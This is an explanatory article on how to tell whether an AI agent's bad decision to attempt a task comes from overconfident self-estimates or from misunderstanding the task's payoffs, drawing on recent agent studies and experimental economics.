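# Separating miscalibrated self-reports from task misunderstanding in agent decisions

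## Why one bad decision can have several causes

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses actions to complete a task. Most agents now run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. An agent might answer a question, repair code or order stock for a warehouse. On many tasks, it can either make an attempt or decline by answering "I don't know" or passing the task to a person. Agents often choose wrongly, attempting tasks and failing when a failed attempt is worse than no attempt.

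To find out why an agent made a bad decision, researchers can ask it how likely it thought it was to succeed. If it answers 90%, and similar attempts succeed half the time, overconfidence may explain the decision. An agent can also give a sound estimate and still decide badly because it misunderstands the consequences of failure, gets the arithmetic wrong, or doesn't use the number it reports when choosing. Economists ran into the same difficulty with human subjects. Nobody can observe a belief directly, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), so researchers have often judged a method of asking about beliefs by how well the answers predict what people do.

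### Confidence, calibration and acting belief

An agent's stated confidence is the probability it reports when asked, here usually the chance that it will succeed at a task or that its answer is right. Researchers grade these reports on calibration and discrimination, and an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70% succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly drawn success received higher confidence than a randomly drawn failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

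An agent that succeeds at half of its tasks and states 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. If it instead states 95% for every task it will complete and 85% for every task it will fail, its AUROC is 1, but it is badly overconfident because its average prediction is 90%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports a milder form of this second pattern. Every model tested overestimated its chances of success, but most discriminated between successes and failures better than chance.

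An agent's acting belief is the probability that best accounts for its choices, and it can differ from the confidence the agent states. If an agent states a 50% chance of success but goes on accepting a task until the penalties make anything under 90% a bad bet, it acts as if its chance were 90%. Barkan and colleagues concede that the confidence a model reports may not be the "true confidence" behind its decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's belief as a hidden number and infer it from the model's answers to 16 prompts about the same case. They call the number a belief only if it predicts answers they held back, so the term does not imply an inner life. How well a stated probability can substitute for the acting belief depends on the model. In the most capable models, a single request for a probability recovered over 90% of the inferred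 number's predictive power, and in weak models it recovered a good deal less.

A good match between report and choice does not make the report accurate. A model can act consistently with its stated probabilities and still be badly miscalibrated, as *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) observes. It can also be well calibrated and act incoherently.

### The decision threshold

How sure an agent should be before it acts depends on the payoffs. Suppose that success earns 1 point, failure costs L points and declining earns 0, and write p for the chance of success. The expected value of an action is the average payoff it would bring over many repetitions: multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the results. For acting, that gives

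p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

Declining is worth 0, so acting is at least as good as declining when p(1 + L) ≥ L, which means when

p ≥ L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of success above which acting is better than declining. With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the agent should always try. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. To produce a desired threshold t, the penalty must be L = t / (1 − t).

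Test designers use the rule in several forms. The net score on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones but not refusals. A score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that a test can drop the penalty and give partial credit t for declining, which produces the same threshold. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining earns nothing, so answering is worth p − t on average, where p is the agent's chance of being right. Given the same threshold, an agent that understood all three schemes would make the same choices under each. But the schemes only supply an incentive,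 and the agent still has to estimate p itself.

Researchers can also estimate the confidence threshold a model actually uses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a curve to a model's decisions and finds the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain.

The formula assumes an agent that cares only about the average payoff. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure outcome to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff, so it would demand more than the threshold before acting. Barkan and colleagues estimate that the models they tested tend to be risk-averse. Risk aversion can explain why an agent declines too often, but not why it acts when it should decline.

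For the rest of the argument, suppose the penalty is 4, which makes the threshold 4/5, or 80%. Suppose also that the true chance of success is 50%, meaning that half of all comparable attempts succeed. Acting then scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5 points on average, while declining scores 0.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested similar payoffs on real models. It gave graduate-level science questions to six models from 2024, set a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty of 4 for a wrong one, and told the models they could refuse. They scored an average of −1.52 a question, about the same as an agent that answered everything and was right half the time. Refusing every question would have scored 0.

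### Six agents that all act

Imagine six agents in this position. Each of them acts and loses 1.5 points on average.

The overconfident agent states a 90% chance of success and applies the rule correctly. It acts because its estimate gives acting an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5. Barkan and colleagues offered models paid coding contracts with a penalty for failure. They interpret most of the models' bad decisions as correct reasoning from overconfident estimates.

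The misinformed agent correctly states 50% but thinks that errors carry no penalty, so it also calculates an expected payoff of +0.5 (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0). It has an incentive misunderstanding, a wrong idea of the rewards for the available actions or of what the task requires. This mistake is plausible. Kalai and colleagues surveyed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority grade answers as simply right or wrong, typically giving zero for both a wrong answer and no answer. Guessing is always the best policy under such grading, and an agent that carried the habit into a setting with penalties would behave like this one.

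The miscalculating agent states 50% and knows the payoffs but makes an arithmetic error. For example, it might write 0.5 × 4 as 0.2 instead of 2 and get an expected value of +0.3. The overriding agent correctly computes −1.5 and acts anyway. Both are application failures, in which the agent has the right estimate and the right rule but decides against what they imply.

Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where an agent overrides its own correct calculation. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) looks for this gap in bandit tasks, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. It extracts the score the model computed for each option from the model's written reasoning, then checks whether the model picked the option with the best score. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) cites bandit experiments in which models gave a correct rationale for 87% of decisions but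 still took the greedy option, the best of those already tried, over the one they had just worked out to be optimal.

The decoupled agent states 50% and acts as if its chance were 90%. Its report is accurate but doesn't affect its choice. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) measured this kind of separation between report and choice by giving models more and more fabricated evidence about unanswerable questions. The models chose to commit 48 percentage points more often, while their stated probability moved about 3 points away from 50%.

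The last agent, the attempt-seeking one, states 50% and correctly computes that acting is worth −1.5 points, but it also values making the attempt. If it values the attempt at 2 points, acting is worth +0.5 to it. Acting is then a mistake by the score but not by the agent's own values.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort failures along similar lines. An agent can act badly because it has false beliefs about the situation, prefers the wrong outcome, or fails to turn sound information and preferences into a choice. These failures can look the same from outside. For each agent, the table adds an observation that would distinguish it from the other five. Some entries rely on a known-odds control, a version of the decision that states the probabilities so that self-assessment plays no part. Here, the payoffs stay the same and the agent is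 told that its chance is exactly 50%.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Choice | Does the stated confidence explain the choice? | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% | Acts | Yes, 90% is above the 80% threshold | Tasks it rates at 90% succeed half the time, and it declines at known odds of 50% |
| Misinformed | 50% | Acts | No | It answers "nothing" to the question what an error costs, and declines once it has the true figure |
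| Miscalculating | 50% | Acts | No | Its written sum contains an error, and it declines once it has the correct result |
| Overriding | 50% | Acts | No | It acts with the correct −1.5 in front of it, and its choices do not follow the payoffs when these change |
| Decoupled | 50% | Acts | No | It declines at known odds of 50%, but on its own tasks it acts until the penalty passes 9 |
| Attempt-seeking | 50% | Acts | No | It acts at known odds of 50%, and declines once declining pays more than 0.5 points |

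The known-odds control separates two of the six agents from the rest. The overconfident and the decoupled agent decline under it because they misestimate their own chances, and their different reports then tell them apart. The other four still act, at least if the miscalculating agent repeats its error. Raising the penalty is less conclusive. The decoupled agent stops acting at a penalty of 9, where the threshold reaches its acting belief of 90%, but an attempt-seeking agent that valued the attempt at 4 points would also stop at 9.

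### Why the diagnosis matters

Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about its diagnosis, or it may treat each question as a burden on the user. A developer who wants the agent to ask more questions has to know which is the cause, because better calibration would not change how much weight the agent gives to that burden.

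The six agents need different repairs too. The overconfident agent needs feedback on its past attempts, or a correction that turns its 90% into 50%. A plain statement of the penalty would stop the misinformed agent. For a related reason, Kalai and colleagues propose that tests print their scoring rule beside the question. The miscalculating agent needs a calculator. The overriding and decoupled agents need training that changes how they decide, or an outside program that decides for them. The attempt-seeking agent needs a reward for declining, or training that changes what it values.

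Applying the wrong repair to any of these agents leaves the loss at 1.5 points. The overconfident agent already accounts for the penalty, so a reminder doesn't change its decision. Calibration training doesn't help the misinformed agent, because its 50% was already right. The overriding agent would disregard a calculator's answer of −1.5, just as it disregards its own. The same division appears in research on training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) contrasts its own method, which trains the model to answer or abstain according to a target in the prompt, with methods that teach a model to state calibrated confidence. Those methods typically still need an outside rule to turn the number into a decision.

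An outside rule is the broadest of these repairs. A program that blocked every attempt with a stated confidence under 80% would stop five of the six agents and let the overconfident one through. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule on a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 and more. GPT-5-nano, whose stated confidence averaged 51%, went from −0.69 to almost exactly 0 on a score that adjusts for the size of the penalty. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged 85%, improved only from −0.78 to −0.46. The rule depends on accurate reports, and much of Gemini's remaining loss plausibly comes from overconfidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding, without the outside rule, changed almost nothing.

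Wu and colleagues' experiment can be read in a similar way. Telling the six models about the payoffs raised their average score on the science questions only from −1.59 to −1.52, so ignorance of the penalty cannot have been the main problem. Using separate prompts for answering the question, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs raised the average to −0.94. Part of the loss therefore came from how the models combined these steps, but more than half came from something else.

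Agents may well have more than one fault, which makes a single failed repair hard to interpret. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence and also thinks that errors carry no penalty. After correcting only its confidence, to 50%, we would find that it still acts because it sees no penalty. After correcting only its belief about the penalty, we would find that it still acts because 90% is above the threshold for acting. Someone who tried either repair alone would wrongly conclude that the fault it addressed was absent.

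A repair can also appear to work when it has only replaced one bad policy with another. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) added a line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". Across 12 versions of small open models, the share of questions the models declined at a 75% threshold rose from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point, so the models were declining nearly everything whatever the threshold. In the running example, such an agent avoids the loss of 1.5 points but also gives up tasks where its chance of success is 95% and acting would earn 0.75 points.

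Deb and Krishnan show how little we can learn from the final result of a longer task. Their agents managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The agents couldn't directly see when ports clogged up or suppliers failed, and each week they had to write down what they believed was going on. Four frontier models identified between 84% and 88% of these hidden problems, typically within a week. But two of the four had higher costs than a fixed ordering rule that ignores every symptom. A developer who saw only the costs might have tried to improve those two models' detection, even though they already identified problems slightly faster than the two that beat the rule.

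## The view that agents misjudge their own chances

The overconfident agent in the running example attempts its task because it estimates a 90% chance of success, which would make the attempt a good bet. On this view, real agents make most of their bad attempts for the same reason. They weigh the payoffs sensibly but overestimate their chances. That overestimate explains both the inflated report and the losing decision. Researchers can also test for it without studying decisions. If a model overstates its chances when it has no payoffs to consider, confusion about the payoffs can't be the reason.

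Barkan and colleagues make the fullest case for this view, in three experiments on models released up to late 2025.

### Predictions before an attempt

The simplest experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks. Barkan and colleagues showed Llama, GPT and Claude models each problem, told them not to solve it, and asked for the percentage chance that they would get it right in a single attempt. Separately, they had the same models write the code and checked whether it worked. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise use it to solve the task before making its prediction. They also warned the models in the prompt that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. If this warning had any effect, it should have lowered the estimates.

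Every model still overestimated its success rate. The overestimate shrank steadily as general capability rose among the Claude models, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The models ranked differently on discrimination, with most Claude models having a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. However, Claude was the only family whose AUROC tended to improve with capability.

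Newer models make the same error. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success before attempting terminal tasks, in which an agent configures systems or repairs code by typing commands. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two small models overestimated theirs by more, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B wasn't optimistic about every task, though. On another, it predicted an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

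### Contracts with a penalty for failure

To connect predictions with decisions, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, so an agent that maximizes average profit would accept whenever its chance of success was above 50%. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. The offers, submissions and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

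The experiment drew on 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, the researchers replaced the tasks that did not fit this pattern. Nine contracts, each solvable or not, allow 2⁹ = 512 orders, and the experiment used all of them, so half of all contracts were solvable. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents a contract.

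Over the nine contracts, GPT-4.1's AUROC rose slightly, its stated confidence and acceptance rate barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began declining far more contracts. By the fifth, it accepted about half of the offers, the same share as an agent with perfect foresight, and its profit rose. But its AUROC didn't improve, and its stated confidence fell only somewhat. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract with only slight gains in AUROC, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. AUROC fell for several smaller models. No model's average prediction fell to 50%, however many times it had failed.

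A small part of that remaining gap comes from the design. Solvable tasks made up 58% of the two pools combined (271 of 464) but only 50% of the contracts, so a model perfectly calibrated on the pools would have looked 8 points overconfident on its first contract. This difference doesn't explain why models stayed overconfident after seeing results in which they failed half the time.

Sonnet 3.5's profit looks odd until we write down what determines it. Let T be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts, and F the share of unsolvable ones. Since each kind makes up half of the offers, the average profit per contract is

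0.5 × T − 0.5 × F = (T − F) / 2.

A hypothetical model only ever states 90% or 70%. It gives the higher number to 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, so its AUROC is 0.70. With a threshold of 50%, it accepts every contract, so T and F are both 1 and it earns nothing. With a threshold of 80%, it accepts only the tasks it rates at 90%, so T is 0.7, F is 0.3, and it earns 20 cents a contract. Its AUROC is the same at both thresholds because the ranking of the tasks hasn't changed. The model therefore had some ability to discriminate even when it accepted everything, but it wasn't using that ability.

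The model in this example could reach the same 20 cents by keeping its threshold at 50% and lowering every estimate by 25 points. This matters because the view discussed here places the fault in the estimates rather than the decision rule. Barkan and colleagues attribute the Sonnet result mostly to a change in the estimates. They argue that the models are risk-averse, so their thresholds are high and a modest drop in confidence puts many tasks below the threshold. An earlier abstract of the same work, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, instead attributes the gains of the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 to "increasing their risk aversion", which would be a change in the decision rule that compensated for estimates that were still wrong.

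On either account, the claim that "the decision rule is sound" needs a qualification. The prompt told the models to maximize profit, which calls for a threshold of 50%. A stricter threshold departs from that instruction, and it helped here only because the stated probabilities were inflated. Barkan and colleagues can support the weaker claim that the models accept contracts when their stated confidence is above some threshold, not necessarily 50%, and decline them otherwise.

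### How the threshold test works, and its weak points

Barkan and colleagues call the models' decisions "approximately rational" given their estimates. To test this, they grouped the contracts by the model's wealth at the time of the offer (its profit so far, which could range from −$8 to +$8). A rational agent may be more cautious at one level of wealth than at another, so they found a separate threshold for each group, the level of stated confidence that best separated acceptances from refusals. They then calculated the share of decisions that fell on the correct side of the threshold. That share, averaged over the groups, was close to 1 for every model.

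If the result means what it appears to mean, it rules out an agent that ignores its own estimate or accepts contracts just to make an attempt. Such an agent's decisions shouldn't match its stated confidence so closely. But an agent can get a high score on this test more easily than it seems.

A model that accepts nearly every contract gets a high score automatically. If it accepts 95% of the contracts in a group, a threshold of zero on its stated confidence reproduces 95% of its decisions, even if that confidence is a random number. The score is informative only when compared with the score from always guessing the more common decision. Sonnet 3.5 does better by this standard than a model that rarely declines. In a group where it accepts half of the contracts, guessing would get only half of its decisions right, so a score close to 1 shows an association between its stated confidence and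 its decisions.

The researchers also fitted and scored each threshold on the same decisions. This makes the fit look better than it is, especially in small groups, and the groups at the extremes are tiny. Only two of the 512 sequences open with eight solvable tasks, so the group with a wealth of $8 can contain about two decisions at most. Fitting the thresholds on some sequences and scoring them on others would have been a stricter test. The further requirement that the choices fit some utility function that rises with profit doesn't make the test any stricter, because any set of thresholds strictly between 0 and 100% produces such a function.

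The wording of the prompt raises a more serious problem. The model had to state its likelihood of success and then its decision, "YES" or "NO", on the same line. Because a language model chooses each word based on the words before it, the percentage may have influenced the decision only because it came first. Or the model may have already been leaning towards a decision and produced a percentage to fit it. Either way, the two would match closely, and we wouldn't learn how an agent decides when it doesn't first state a probability.

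The instructions also gave the model the rule that the experiment tested for, which was to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed". They added that an earlier failure on an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more judicious. A model that followed these instructions would show a threshold, probably a strict one, regardless of how it would behave without them. And since every contract paid and cost $1, the experiment can't show whether the threshold moves when the payoffs do. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty.

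Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that their first two experiments excluded hidden reasoning, which most current agents use. They also had no human baseline, though they cite research on trivia and drawings in which models discriminated about as well as people or better. They use the threshold test to address the worry that reported confidence may not guide the decision, so their response depends on the strength of that test. The evidence for overestimation is stronger because the BigCodeBench predictions involved no decision.

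### Estimates during and after the work

An agent might misjudge a task at first and correct itself while working on it. The third experiment tested this on 499 usable issues from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on each issue with up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After every call they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding, and after submitting they estimated whether the fix had worked. The models were told in the prompt that the accuracy of these estimates mattered, not whether they solved the issue, so they had no reason to overstate their chances.

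All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less so. For four models, all from OpenAI, the final estimates distinguished successes from failures significantly better than the estimates made after the first call. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on the issues they would resolve and slowly on the ones they wouldn't, so the gap between the two was wide until confidence on the unresolved issues caught up. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

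Success on these issues can be predicted, so unpredictability can't explain why agents misjudge their chances. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites an outside predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-Bench Verified from fixed properties of the task, before any work began. Much of an agent's own score may likewise reflect those properties rather than self-monitoring. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that pooling step-by-step estimates mixes real foresight with the difficulty of the task and the depth of the run. Barkan and colleagues computed AUROC separately at each step, which deals with much of the depth problem but not with task difficulty. A model that could tell hard issues from easy ones would still score well even if it noticed nothing about how its own attempt was going.

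Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied the same question on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which call for changes across several files. Three models produced solutions, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success at three stages. Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run or change it. During the attempt, it saw the work so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch and was asked either just to judge whether it was correct or to look for bugs first.

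| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate at 25% of the run | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate at 75% of the run | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate after plain review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
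| AUROC after plain review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini had the widest gap after a finished attempt, predicting 77% success and achieving 22%. Seeing the patch didn't help any of the three models tell successes from failures, and all had slightly higher AUROC before the attempt than after a plain review. In one case, an estimator gave a 45% chance of success in advance because the fix depended on a name it couldn't look up. The reviewer gave 82% after reading a tidy patch, but the patch failed. With so few tasks, the AUROC differences could be chance, but a plausible-looking patch may well reassure a reviewer more than it should.

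Claude's confidence fell during the run by about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, which suggests that the drop wasn't self-correction. By the end, Claude was 10 points too pessimistic. An agent that used these estimates to decide when to give up would abandon attempts that were going to succeed as well as ones that were going to fail.

The bug hunt gave average estimates closer to the true success rate than a plain review or a prediction before the attempt did, but it cost roughly twice as much as a plain review. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by nearly the same amount on working patches (11 points) as on broken ones (12 points). A statistical correction that maps stated confidence to observed success rates cut the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. But with an AUROC of 0.58, most of the corrected estimates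 must lie near 35%, so an agent with a threshold of 80% would decline practically everything. For Gemini and Claude, the bug hunt lowered confidence more on broken patches than on working ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude), which would be a real gain in judgment if it held up in a larger sample. Kaddour and colleagues also tried taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the attempt, which helped GPT and Claude, but less than the bug hunt did.

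Favoritism toward a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a check on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar gap among agents doing long web research tasks. Their average confidence at the halfway point was 77%, and their success rate was 31%. Like the SWE-bench Pro study, it measured the agents' estimates but not how they would act on them. These results make it very hard to dispute that the estimates are wrong, but the evidence that agents' decisions follow from those estimates still comes only from the contracts.

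### Why the tasks an agent accepts look worst

The averages above cover every task in a test, but in practice an agent attempts only some of its tasks, and it tends to choose those it is most confident about. Those are also the tasks where it is most likely to have overestimated its chances.

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on every task and estimates that chance as 50%, 70% and 90% equally often. Its average estimate is 70%, which is accurate. With the penalty of 4 from the running example, the threshold is 80%, so the agent acts only when its estimate is 90%. It is therefore overconfident by 20 percentage points on the tasks it accepts, and it loses 0.5 points per attempt on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4). The loss arises because the estimates contain random error and the rule selects the high ones, even though the rule and the average estimate are both correct.

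Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and auction theorists call a closely related effect the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. The winner tends to be whoever overestimated the jar's value the most. The problem gets worse with more competition. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit. An agent that searches a long list of tasks for the most promising one faces the same problem as the larger groups.

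The effect can be large when most options are bad. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a proposed change that makes a system worse by some amount e, where the measurement of its effect has random error with a standard deviation of e. The error averages zero over all measurements, but about 1.53e among the changes that measure as improvements and so get accepted.

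An agent that was well calibrated at every level of confidence would avoid this problem, because it would succeed at 90% of the tasks it rated at 90%. The agent in the example isn't, since it succeeds at only 70% of those tasks. Even good calibration on past tasks may not be enough. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and calibrated on the historical data, but choosing the option with the best predicted outcome leads to the one region where its predictions fail.

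*Confident at the moment of action* describes a chess variant in which each side can secretly transfer royal status from its king to another piece, and capturing the royal piece wins. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures on squares to which it had given at least a 50% chance, and the royal piece was there only once. Four other set-ups did better, from 2 of 14 with GPT-5 mini to 4 of 8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though these samples are very small.

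Selection explains some of this, though not the kind of selection in the example. Players capture pieces that are easy to capture, and those are less likely to be the royal piece. But the model's probabilities were still less accurate than an equal guess among the opponent's remaining pieces when the study scored them on all turns from the point where the royal piece could have moved, whether or not there was a capture. So the model was overconfident even without selection, though less so. The task may also have been close to impossible, since no predictor in the study reliably beat the equal guess. That difficulty doesn't justify a 50% estimate, because a predictor with nothing to go on should spread its probability thinly across the pieces.

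Anyone who checks only the tasks an agent attempted will therefore measure its overconfidence on those tasks correctly but overstate its overconfidence in general. Telling the two apart also requires knowing whether the agent would have succeeded at the tasks it declined. The contract experiment has this information because the researchers knew in advance which tasks the models could solve.

### The same error in people

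Experimental economists found a similar pattern in human decisions. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had people decide whether to enter a market with room for only a few profitable firms. An entrant's payoff depended on its rank, which was determined by chance in some rounds and by a test of skill in others. More people entered when skill counted, and they earned less. Many of them expected entrants as a group to lose money and entered anyway. The payoffs were the same in both kinds of round, so a failure to understand them can't explain the difference. The chance rounds served much the same purpose as a known-odds control for an AI agent.

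Entry was higher still among volunteers who had signed up knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have overlooked that their rivals had also signed up because they thought they were good. This is the same mistake that bidders make in the jar auction, except that the volunteers made it about their own ability.

"Overconfidence" covers several errors, however. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), Don Moore and Paul Healy separated overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. The market experiment mainly concerns how people rate themselves relative to others, while the coding studies measure overestimation of one's own performance. The human result is therefore a precedent for the method more than for the exact error.

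Moore and Healy also showed that people tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. Reasonable guessing can produce this pattern without any vanity. Someone who usually solves 60% of problems, and has only a vague impression of a new set, can reasonably guess about 60%. If they solve only 22% of the new set, that guess is far too high. Tests of AI agents favor hard tasks, so some of the overconfidence measured in those tests could come from reasonable guesses.

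If hard test questions caused the overestimate, it should shrink on easier tasks and eventually reverse. Suvarna and colleagues found that it barely shrank. GLM-5.2 solved 62% of the tasks on the harder benchmark and overestimated its success rate by 15 points. It solved 73% on the easier one and still overestimated by 13 points, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain its bias.

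## The view that agents misunderstand the task or its incentives

The misinformed agent in the running example correctly estimates its chance of success at 50%, but still loses 1.5 points per attempt on average because it thinks errors carry no penalty. If that were true, attempting the task would be the right choice. Someone who saw only the choice might wrongly call the agent overconfident or fond of gambling. On this view, many apparent biases arise in the same way. The agent has accurate beliefs about itself and ordinary aims, but misunderstands the task or its incentives.

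Economists have argued for decades about whether their subjects misunderstand the task or its incentives, because subjects often have to learn unfamiliar rules in a few minutes. They use the term "game-form misconception" for a mistake about the game form, meaning the rules that connect choices to payoffs.

### How a misread rule can look like a preference

Asking someone directly for the lowest price at which they would sell an item invites haggling, so many economics experiments use a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. The seller names a price, and the experimenter draws another at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the named one, the seller sells the item at the drawn price. Otherwise the seller keeps it.

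The seller does best by naming what the item is worth to them, because the named price affects whether the item sells but not how much the seller is paid for it. If the item is worth $2 and the draw is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $6, a seller who asks for $4 turns down every draw between $2 and $4, even though each is more than the item is worth. That seller ends up with $3.00 on average, compared with $3.33 for a seller who asks for $2.

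Now suppose the seller thinks that a sale pays the price they named, as if this were a first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid. The chance of a sale at price b is (6 − b) / 6, so the seller expects to gain

(b − 2) × (6 − b) / 6

over keeping the item. This is largest at b = 4. A buyer who also values the item at $2, and who makes the same mistake, expects to gain (2 − b) × b / 6, which is largest at b = 1. Two people with identical tastes therefore name $4 and $1, and an economist who trusted the procedure would conclude that owning a thing makes people value it more.

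In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) tested the procedure with cards that subjects knew the experimenters would redeem for $2, so their tastes couldn't justify asking for any other price. Only about one subject in six asked for a price within five cents of $2 on the first try. Cason and Plott attribute the errors to some subjects mistaking the procedure for a first-price auction and conclude that economists shouldn't assume a choice reveals a preference.

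It is less clear exactly what mistake subjects make. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the result, but the results of the same group's further tests didn't fit a simple confusion with a first-price auction. When a demanding second task uses up subjects' attention, random choice describes their prices better than first-price bidding does. This affects the remedy, because a clear explanation can correct a specific wrong idea but won't help much if someone has stopped paying attention.

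Explaining the task clearly did seem to work in the best-known case. In experiments with coffee mugs, owners typically asked for about twice as much as other people offered. Economists attributed this gap to an endowment effect, meaning that people value a thing more once they own it. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler, in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap* (2005), repeated the experiment but explained the pricing procedure with worked examples, gave subjects paid practice and kept their decisions anonymous. The gap disappeared, with the median buyer offering $6 and the median seller asking for $5.

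In a 2011 comment, Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden pointed to data that Plott and Zeiler had collected in the same study but left out of their paper. The data came from practice rounds with lottery tickets, in which sellers still asked for much more than buyers offered. Isoni and colleagues ran the procedure again and confirmed both results, no gap for mugs and a lasting gap for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler replied that the practice rounds were meant to train subjects, whose mistakes during training had contaminated the data. But a gap also remains among buyers and sellers who show that they understand a version of the pricing rule. So the gap can occur without misunderstanding, although misunderstanding can also produce it, as the $4 and $1 prices show. And because Plott and Zeiler changed several things at once, we can't tell from their result whether better understanding closed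 the gap for mugs.

### Taking away the motive

Researchers can use training to try to remove the misunderstanding and see whether the behavior goes away. They can also remove the motive that an explanation based on preference requires. Any behavior that remains must then have another cause.

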